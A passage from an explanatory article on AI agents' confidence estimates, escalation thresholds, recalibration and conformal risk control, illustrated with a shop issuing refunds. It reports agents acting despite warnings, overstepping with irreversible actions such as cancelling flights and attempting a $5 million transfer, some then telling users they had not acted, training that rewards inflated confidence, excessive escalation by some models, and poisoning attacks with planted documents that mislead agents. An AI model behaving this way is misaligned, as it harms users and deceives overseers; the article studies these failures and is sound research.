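Agreement among models wasn't a reliable sign that they were right either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

The tasks were hard, so the overconfidence looks worse than it would on routine work, where the same estimates might be about right. The weak ranking is a more serious problem for a confidence threshold than the overconfidence is.

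### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

Platt scaling is a standard way to relabel scores from a log of past results. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a success rate. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's estimates after the work, the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and results, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. (On new tasks the error would probably be larger, since chance alone moves the success rate in a sample of 100 by about 5 points.)

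The recalibration curve keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC stays at about 0.58. Because the scores barely separate good patches from bad, accurate scores must stay close to the overall success rate of 35 percent. If the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 puts 95 percent of the recalibrated scores between about 23 and 49 percent. A gate set at 90 percent would release almost nothing. Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the gate would release only about one patch in ten on tasks this hard.

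Recalibration is still worth doing. Without it, many bad patches would have passed a 70 percent confidence threshold. The recalibrated scores correctly show that someone needs to check every patch, although this saves the operator no work.

### Predicting errors in content moderation

To improve the ranking itself, *LLM Performance Predictors* combines several weak signals. Nine language models judged whether 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages broke moderation rules. Each answer was a single digit meaning "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the rule doesn't cover this". The researchers then trained a simple linear model to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the probabilities of the possible digits, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers.

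With GPT-4o mini on text, the trained predictor raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.93. The test set had 900 judgments, 150 of them wrong. The best rule based on token probabilities alone sent 331 judgments to human moderators, while the predictor sent 148. The published accuracy scores imply that the rule caught 117 errors and the predictor 105, so the predictor cut reviews per error caught from 2.8 to 1.4.

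The study reports that the predictor reduced costs to $38, compared with $132 for the simpler rule and $127 for no review. The formula double-counts errors, which inflates those savings. The table shows the savings recalculated on the assumption that a missed error costs $1 and reviewers catch every error they see.

| Policy | Errors missed | Reviews | Cost if a review is $0.64 | Cost if a review is $0.125 |
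|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 150 | 0 | $150 | $150 |
| Token probabilities | 33 | 331 | $245 | $74 |
| Trained predictor | 45 | 148 | $140 | $64 |

At the study's own price for a review, the predictor does much better than the simpler rule but saves only 7 percent compared with never reviewing. At the kettle's cost ratio of 8, shown in the last column, it saves 58 percent.

Results on video were mixed. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and two of the open models showed no reduction in cost. The predictor was trained on only about 800 videos, compared with about 3,500 text judgments. A shop would have the same shortage of training data for rare actions, since it might log thousands of refunds but only a few dozen account deletions.

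Leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5 to 15 percent, so it can still be useful in combination with other signals even though it is poor on its own. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering inflated their confidence and worsened calibration, and the researchers dropped that step.

### The newest models

Most of the models in these two studies are at least a year old. Later models are well calibrated on some tasks and just as overconfident on others. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but the confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The same model's confidence was 16 points too high when it answered questions as an agent.

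A stronger version of the same model was far worse at predicting its own success in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It expected to settle 62 percent of the 87 suitable conjectures but settled only 9 of them (10 percent). It was better at judging which conjectures it was more likely to settle, with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 percent or above, and 5 of the other 70.

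Part of the gap arises because the model chose conjectures where it rated its chances highly, so it was bound to select some where it had overrated them. A confidence threshold has the same effect. The actions that pass it include a disproportionate share of those the agent has overrated, so an agent whose confidence is right on average can still be overconfident about the actions that pass. The shop should check calibration separately for those actions.

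Some models are now underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27 percent of the time, but its average stated confidence was 17.5 percent. It named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in 0.3 percent of its answers, compared with about 3 percent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, stating 43 percent confidence and being right 5 percent of the time.

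*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that on command-line tasks, GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its chances of success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models by 22 to 41. Every model lowered its estimate on the harder of two sets of tasks, but by less than its success rate fell. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared models that check other systems' answers for invented claims. Among its specialized judging models, the dataset explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15 percent. A vendor's calibration figures may therefore be a poor guide to an agent's calibration on refunds, so the shop has to measure calibration on its own actions.

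Reviewing finished work is also still hard for AI models. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models each review the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67 percent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share.

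Over all 810 reviews, the models accepted 59 percent of wrong patches and 91 percent of correct ones. If 83 percent of incoming patches are correct, roughly the rate in the benchmark, acceptance by such a reviewer raises the chance that a patch is correct from 83 percent to only 89 percent. The true figure may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check for something that wasn't in the original request.

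### Rewards for finishing

Training can make an agent's confidence less reliable. Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned the most reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, encourages guessing. An agent with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by going ahead and nothing by asking, so it learns never to ask.

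The reward for escalating works as a confidence threshold. If a right action earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an escalation e, then acting earns more on average than escalating whenever p, the probability that the action is right, is above e. To match the cost formula, e should be 1 − 1/R, or 0.875 for the kettle. A developer who gives no reward for escalating in effect sets the agent's threshold at zero, whatever threshold the operator's gate uses.

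Even the right value of e doesn't make the agent's stated confidence accurate, because the reward depends only on what the agent does. The problem could be worse if the agent trains behind a gate that checks its stated confidence and earns credit only for finished tasks. Stating 99 percent would get every action through, so training would favour high numbers regardless of the evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research that traces overconfidence to this kind of reward training, while models that learn only by imitating examples tend to be better calibrated.

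One remedy is to reward accurate confidence directly. Let c be the stated confidence and Y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is

1 − (c − Y)²

An agent with a 70 percent chance of success scores 0.79 on average if it reports 70 percent confidence and about 0.73 if it reports 95 percent, so it scores best by reporting its actual chance of success.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model this way on simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. On the shopping tasks, training that rewarded only task success left the AUROC at 0.56. Some of the improvement may reflect how far along the agent was, since the step number and the length of its output predicted success about as well as its stated confidence in two of the three settings.

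The same training also made token probabilities less reliable. Before it, they predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterwards, on the games and the shopping tasks, their AUROC fell below 0.5, which means they tended to be higher on steps that led to failure. An operator who uses token probabilities to decide when an agent may act therefore has to test them again whenever the vendor updates the model.

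### Text that raises confidence

An attacker who can't change an agent's confidence threshold may still be able to change what the agent reads. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) planted false documents in a database that a model used to answer questions about building rules. The model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With clean documents, 91 percent of the answers it rated 5 were right. With the false documents added, it still rated 75 percent of its answers 5, but only 62 percent of those were right, and its ratings no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.49).

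Recalibrating the agent's confidence on clean records does not protect against an attack. A shop that had learned from such records that a confidence rating of 5 means a 91 percent chance of being right would let the agent issue $40 refunds at that rating. It would expect to lose an average of about $3.40 on each refund, but under attack it would lose about $15.

An agent can remain confident when misleading content leads it to a wrong answer or action. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers put one misleading article at the top of an agent's search results. The accuracy of every frontier model they tested fell sharply, although true sources were a few clicks away. The agents searched about as much as before, and their stated confidence stayed high. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that two older models became more confident in their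 wrong answers as misleading documents made up more of what they read. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that agents reading web pages with planted text often stay highly confident while choosing the wrong action.

If nobody has attacked the shop yet, its log can't reveal this weakness. The shop can test for it by planting false documents in a copy of its system and measuring calibration again. Until then, it is safer to keep separate records for actions that rest on text from strangers, and to give a high confidence score less weight when only a customer's email supports it.

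## Whether language models follow a threshold they are given

A shop could write in its agent's instructions, "Issue a refund only if you are at least 87.5 percent sure." To follow this, the agent has to estimate how likely it is to be right, compare the estimate with the threshold, and act on the result. Even an agent with a perfect estimate can fail at the other two steps.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested those two steps by telling each model how accurate it was likely to be. They used five datasets of human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer preferred, and whom people would save in a self-driving car dilemma. They ran the tests on eight models, two from each of four families.

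Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint, for example that the lender approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The basic version of the test didn't mention costs.

### Thresholds that nobody set

The researchers inferred each model's implicit threshold from its choices. They plotted the share of cases the model escalated against the accuracy given in the hint, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 percent. For example, a line that falls from 70 percent escalation at 60 percent accuracy to 30 percent escalation at 90 percent accuracy gives an implicit threshold of 75 percent. The last column of the table converts each threshold into the cost ratio R that would justify it.

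| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold above 100 percent would escalate most cases even if it were always right. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

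None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models what an error cost. But a shop that leaves the decision to the model gets whatever threshold the model has. For the 100 refunds, Qwen3.5-9B's threshold of 56 percent would cost the shop $500 instead of $380.

The implicit threshold also makes the models look more consistent than they are. A model with a real threshold would escalate every case below a certain accuracy and none above it. The models' escalation rates instead fell gradually, and some rose again at higher accuracies. On the self-driving dilemmas, the six models tested escalated between 68 and 98 percent of cases, and the hint made little difference.

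The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to estimate its confidence that it was right. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with 80 percent confidence and 78 percent accuracy, but its confidence ranged from 38 points too low on some loans to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. Mixtral 8x7B escalated heavily even though its behavior implied 97 percent confidence. Its overconfidence partly offsets its tendency to escalate, so correcting only its confidence would make it escalate even more.

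### Stating the costs

In the next tests, the models were told that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, so the right confidence threshold for acting was 75 percent. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that ratio. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem at greater length before answering.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
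| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so it chose no better between acting and escalating. GPT-5-mini benefited from either, perhaps because its lowest reasoning setting still allows a little reasoning.

These percentages count every wrong choice equally, although some are much more expensive than others. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, acting at 74 percent accuracy costs an average of 20 cents more than a review, while acting at 50 percent costs $5 more. A model that chooses wrongly in a fifth of cases could therefore lose very little or a great deal. The tests with reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the other tests.

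DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The examples showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, subtract it from 100 percent to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. After training on three kinds of decision and six cost ratios from 2 to 50, the model made the right choice 100 percent of the time in every test except one set of hotel cases with costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3 percent. The researchers attribute this to a tie between the two costs. The model scored 100 percent on the film choices even though it hadn't trained on them.

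That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint supplied the hardest part of the problem. Without the hint, the score fell to about 84 percent on the two datasets tested, and even that overstates the model's ability. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Any figure in that range leads to escalation when the cost ratio is 8 or more and to action when it is 2 or 4, so the model was mostly responding to the cost ratio and ignoring the case. At a ratio of 4, where the details of the case matter most, it was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

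The training taught the model to apply the cost formula, which a program can do in one line. It may still be useful when the costs are described in ordinary prose, since the model handled new wordings well. But the training doesn't give a shop a reliable accuracy figure for each refund, and a shop that already has one can apply the threshold without any training.

### A scoring rule that contains the threshold

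Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a threshold, t, in every test question given to a model. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct is above the stated threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent.

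The rule is the cost formula with escalation scored as zero. A correct action scores 1 because it saves the cost of one review. A wrong action costs as much as R reviews but also saves one, so the penalty is R − 1 and the confidence threshold t is 1 − 1/R. For the kettle, R is 8, so the penalty is 7 and the threshold is 87.5 percent. The agent should issue a refund at 93 percent confidence, which scores 0.44 on average, and escalate one at 80 percent, which would score −0.60 if issued.

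Most tests of language models penalize caution. A review of ten popular benchmarks found only one that might give any credit for admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), from the same group, compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right, 20.8 percent wrong and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

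This scoring rule is closely related to the Brier reward for honest confidence. Suppose a developer wants a model to do well at every threshold. Multiplying all the scores by 1 − t doesn't change any decision, and it means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. As before, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states confidence c and answers whenever the threshold is below c, its total over all thresholds is

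∫₀ᶜ (Y − t) dt = cY − c²/2

Twice this total is 2cY − c². The Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)², differs from this only by 1 − Y, which doesn't depend on c. Using the Brier reward to train a model to report honest confidence is therefore like training it on the answer-or-abstain rule at every threshold at once. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalence for one existing training method.

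### Models that know the penalty and answer anyway

Without special training, many models hardly react to a stated penalty for errors. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models penalties of up to 100 points per error. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure, but the models kept answering almost everything. On a set of very hard exam questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67 percent. With penalties of 10 or more, it made the choice that its stated confidence implied only 26 percent of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding changed almost nothing.

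The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. Every model's score on the hard exam improved. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to −0.004, on a scale where getting everything wrong scores roughly −1 and never answering scores 0. But no model reached 0. Most of the improvement came from answering less, and because the models were overconfident, too many wrong answers still met the threshold.

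Larger models respond better to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the stakes as partial credit for abstaining. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, each would have scored higher by never answering. Having the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent helped at every penalty. At a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

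### Training a model to follow a target

Earlier attempts to train one model to follow many thresholds failed, and He and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the usual training method scales scores. The model tries each question several times, and training rewards attempts that beat the group's average, after dividing each attempt's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose four attempts abstain, scoring 0, and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so each wrong attempt ends up at −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the spread is 4.5, so the result is still −1. The division removes the size of the penalty, which is the model's only indication of how cautious to be.

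He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties would otherwise dominate training. As the target in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 percent, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks.

An accuracy of 81 percent is still well short of a 90 percent target. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On one benchmark where the model could answer about 5 percent of the questions correctly, its accuracy averaged 38 points below the target, almost the same as for a model trained only to answer correctly. The training made the model respond to the number in its prompt, but on these questions it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

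The study also compared training a model to follow a target with an outside rule, in which a program applies the threshold to the confidence stated by a model of the same size trained to state it. When errors and unanswered questions were both counted, the outside rule did better with the smaller model and worse with the larger one. The models stated confidence only in steps of 10 points, so a program can't distinguish between two refunds that both score 0.9. The model trained to follow a target responded to changes of about one point. However, the tests stopped at a target of 95 percent, and deleting an account requires 99 percent if a wrong deletion costs 100 times as much as a review.

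Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, got better results by training a separate "selector" to judge whether a model's proposed answer was right. The system released an answer only if the selector's calibrated score was above the threshold. On trivia questions, at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, it answered 31 percent of questions and got 14.5 percent of those wrong. When it used the original model's own calibrated score instead, it answered 20 percent and got 23 percent of those wrong.

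Four ways of training the answering model itself gave no consistent gains. That comparison is a little unfair, since each of those runs used only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000 and He and colleagues used 30,000. Training the selector was also faster, taking under 40 minutes per run instead of about two hours.

The selector did much worse on a second set of questions that it hadn't been calibrated on. At a threshold of 85 percent, 34 percent of the answers it released were wrong. Never answering would have scored higher than the selector did over the two thresholds. Moving the threshold into a separate program ensures that it is applied, but the confidence score can still be wrong when the cases change.

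### Agents that should stop or ask

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents with tools on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing fact or a broken tool, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

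The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. On average, models handled 81 percent of the tasks where they should act but only 59 percent of those where they should stop. Success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. All 17 models are older than today's best, so current rates may be higher.

The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5 percent of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email, and in 61.8 percent of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because there weren't enough simulated funds. In 2.6 percent of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the action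 and then told the user that it hadn't.

The agent often had the information it needed. In 74 percent of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, a tool had returned that sign before the agent failed. Raising the threshold in the instructions may do little to stop an agent that reads a warning and carries on.

Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gives coding agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that they can discover only as they work. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking good questions improved both its questions and its success at the tasks, including in areas it hadn't trained on. The reward was based on F1, which here combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of problems the agent asked about.

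F1 ignores costs, though. Suppose a set of tasks contains 12 problems. One agent asks 36 questions and finds all 12 problems, while another asks 4 questions and finds 4. Both have an F1 of 0.5. If a question costs $5 and a missed problem $40, the first agent costs $180 and the second $340. Training on F1 may teach an agent to notice problems, but it also gives the agent a trade-off between asking questions and missing problems that the shop didn't choose.

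*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that a question an agent can't answer at first may become answerable as it searches and finds more evidence. Training such an agent has to teach it when to keep searching as well as when to give up.

### In the instructions or in a separate program

The best argument for putting the threshold in the model's instructions is that the agent can use it before it proposes anything. An agent told that a wrong cancellation is expensive could look for a replacement flight before proposing to cancel the original. A separate program that receives only the proposed cancellation can block it but can't plan a better order of steps. The agent can also consider losses that aren't recorded as numbers, for example when a customer mentions that her account holds her late father's photographs.

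A separate program is more dependable because it applies the 87.5 percent threshold exactly, and the shop can check its decisions in a log. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would leave the program's threshold unchanged, whereas the model's own implicit threshold would drop by 38 points. The confidence score would still need recalibrating for the new model. A customer might persuade an agent by email that a case is an exception, but couldn't change a rule held outside the model.

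For actions that can do real damage, the evidence favours having a program enforce the threshold. The instructions should still state the costs, because stating them improved the choices of both models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, especially when combined with reasoning. For the account deletion, those costs are $5 for an unnecessary question and $500 for a wrong deletion. With this arrangement, the agent could escalate a case that the program would allow, but could not act on one that the program would stop.

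This arrangement doesn't protect the shop from an agent that escalates too often. If the agent escalates before proposing an action, the program has no score to compare with the threshold. The shop can require a proposed action and a confidence score with every escalation, and use the log to find the cases that staff didn't need to see. With a model like Llama 3.3 70B, most escalations could be unnecessary.

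## Setting a threshold from test data with a known error limit

A shop can set a threshold by taking past cases whose outcomes it knows, sorting them by score, and counting the errors that each possible cut-off would have let through. It doesn't have to assume that a score of 0.90 means a 90 percent chance of being right. The table shows these counts for ten invented refunds.

| Score | Result | Coverage with this cut-off | Wrong refunds among those issued |
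|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 of 1 |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0 of 2 |
| 0.96 | Right | 30% | 0 of 3 |
| 0.94 | Right | 40% | 0 of 4 |
| 0.91 | Wrong | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.90 | Right | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.86 | Right | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 0.72 | Right | 90% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives an error-coverage curve. A shop that tolerates errors in 15 percent of the refunds it issues would set the cut-off at 0.86 and automate 70 percent of them. The curve depends only on how the agent ranks the refunds, so it would be identical if the agent had scored them from 1 to 10 in the same order.

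Even with a perfect ranking, an agent that is wrong in a share μ of cases has to escalate at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases to meet an error limit of α. For the log of 100 refunds, 20 of them wrong, a 5 percent limit means escalating at least 15.8 percent. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends this calculation as the first check, before choosing a threshold.

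An error limit is also different from the cost threshold. For the $40 kettle, one error costs as much as eight reviews, so a manager might set the limit at one error in eight, or 12.5 percent. In the log of 100 refunds, a cut-off of 0.80 meets that limit, with 10 errors in 80, but it costs the shop $500, compared with $380 at a cut-off of 0.95. The 40 refunds scored 0.80 are wrong one time in five, but the 40 scored 0.95 have so few errors that the average stays within the limit. To follow the cost rule, the shop has to apply its limit to the refunds that each lower cut-off adds, whereas the methods below limit only the average error rate.

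### From an observed error rate to a guaranteed one

One error in seven refunds is weak evidence that the true error rate is near 14 percent. Suppose n refunds pass the cut-off and k of them are wrong. The upper bound b on the true error rate is the solution of

Σ C(n, j)·bʲ·(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j refunds from n, and δ is the risk that the bound is too low. With δ at 5 percent, one error in seven refunds gives a bound of 52 percent, and 100 errors in 700 gives a bound of about 17 percent.

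*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this bound to choose a cut-off automatically. The algorithm needs a trained model, any score that ranks cases, a labelled sample, an error limit and δ. It runs a binary search over cut-offs, moving lower when the bound is within the limit and higher when it isn't. The bound computed at any step could be too low by chance, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps, which is 13 for 5,000 cases. The true error rate among accepted cases then stays within the final bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

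One test of the method used an image classifier that was right 93.5 percent of the time. With a 1 percent error limit and δ set to 0.1 percent, the classifier classified 79 percent of new images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general method, which treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The shop lists candidate thresholds before looking at the test data, and chooses values for the error limit α and for δ. For each threshold, it calculates the probability of seeing no more errors than it observed if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the sum above with b replaced by α. A threshold passes if this probability is at most δ. In the simplest version, the shop starts with the strictest threshold, works down, and stops at the first failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every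 threshold that passed has a true error rate within the limit, so the shop can pick the one with the highest coverage.

Here is the procedure with invented data, and with α and δ both at 5 percent.

| Threshold | Refunds at or above it | Wrong | Chance of so few errors if the true rate is 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 0.2% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 400 | 10 | 0.9% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 600 | 24 | 15% | Fail |

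The shop should set the threshold at 0.95. At 0.90 the observed error rate is 4 percent, which is within the limit, but an agent with a true error rate of 5 percent would have an observed rate of 4 percent or less in 15 percent of such tests.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order takes much less evidence than testing each one separately. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that tests 20 thresholds separately and divides δ equally among them. Each threshold would then have to pass at 0.25 percent. Of the three in the table, only 0.99 would pass, and the agent would issue half as many refunds.

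In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) compared Learn then Test with simpler ways of choosing a threshold, such as taking scores at face value. They used models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, for decisions such as whether to block a message. The simpler methods exceeded the error limit in about half of the settings, while Learn then Test, with δ set at 10 percent, exceeded it in 7.8 percent. Calibration again varied with the task. One model's scores were off by an average of 3 points on a moderation dataset and 29 points on a dataset of scientific papers.

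### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

Conformal prediction starts with several possible actions and removes the implausible ones. It requires a model that scores every option, a set of past cases with the right option marked, and a tolerable failure rate ε. The method takes the score the model gave the right option in each past case and sets a cut-off that leaves only a few of those scores below it. With 99 cases and ε at 15 percent, 14 may fall below. In a new case, the agent keeps every option that scores at or above the cut-off. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a human.

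A customer who bought two kettles wants a refund on one. With a cut-off of 0.20, if the model scores the two orders 0.70 and 0.25, both remain and the agent asks her which she means. If the scores are 0.93 and 0.05, only the first remains and the agent refunds it without asking. The method guarantees that the remaining options include the right one in at least 85 percent of new cases.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave an early demonstration with a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option's score is the probability that the model assigns to its letter. The researchers used 400 labelled cases to set the cut-off.

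The table shows two experiments with real robots. The "simple rule" keeps adding options until their scores reach a fixed total. The researchers tuned this total to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simple rule | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
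| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, simple rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | – | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo hit its targets for choosing the right plan and asked less often than the simple rule. The kitchen robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks because it sometimes dropped things, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but the system then has to ask more often. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met the 85 percent target for plans but asked in 86 percent of cases.

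Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the person answers correctly. If the person in the kitchen chose wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans could fall by up to 7 percentage points.

Another limitation is that the 85 percent covers all tasks, including those where a person helped. Out of 100 kitchen tasks, the robot acts alone in 33. The guarantee would still hold if all 15 permitted failures were among those 33, which would be an error rate of 45 percent. Someone deciding how far to trust an unsupervised agent would probably want to know the error rate when it acts alone.

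### Limiting losses instead of errors

Conformal risk control extends the idea to mistakes of different sizes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, allow any loss that has a maximum, B, and never grows as the threshold becomes stricter. The shop picks the loosest threshold for which

(total loss in n test cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B is the same as counting one imaginary extra case with the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Suppose the shop has 999 past requests for $40 refunds and will accept an average loss of $1 per request. The total loss plus $40 can't exceed $1,000, so the shop can choose the loosest threshold that lets through no more than 24 wrong refunds.

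The standard method requires a loss that never grows as the threshold gets stricter. The share of wrong refunds among those issued breaks this rule. In the table of ten refunds, raising the cut-off from 0.86 to 0.91 increases that share from 14 to 20 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the rule, the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount. The standard method can therefore limit the errors per request received, but not the errors per refund issued. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that break the rule.

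The harmful share of all the actions an agent proposes is easily confused with the harmful share of those it carries out. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A separate model scores the danger of each tap or typed message, and the method sets the score above which the system stops the action. The formula limits harmful actions as a share of all those proposed, but the paper describes a setting of 1 percent as meaning that, on average, no more than 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions, carries out 200 and does harm with 10, it is within the 1 percent limit, though 5 percent of the actions it carried out were harmful.

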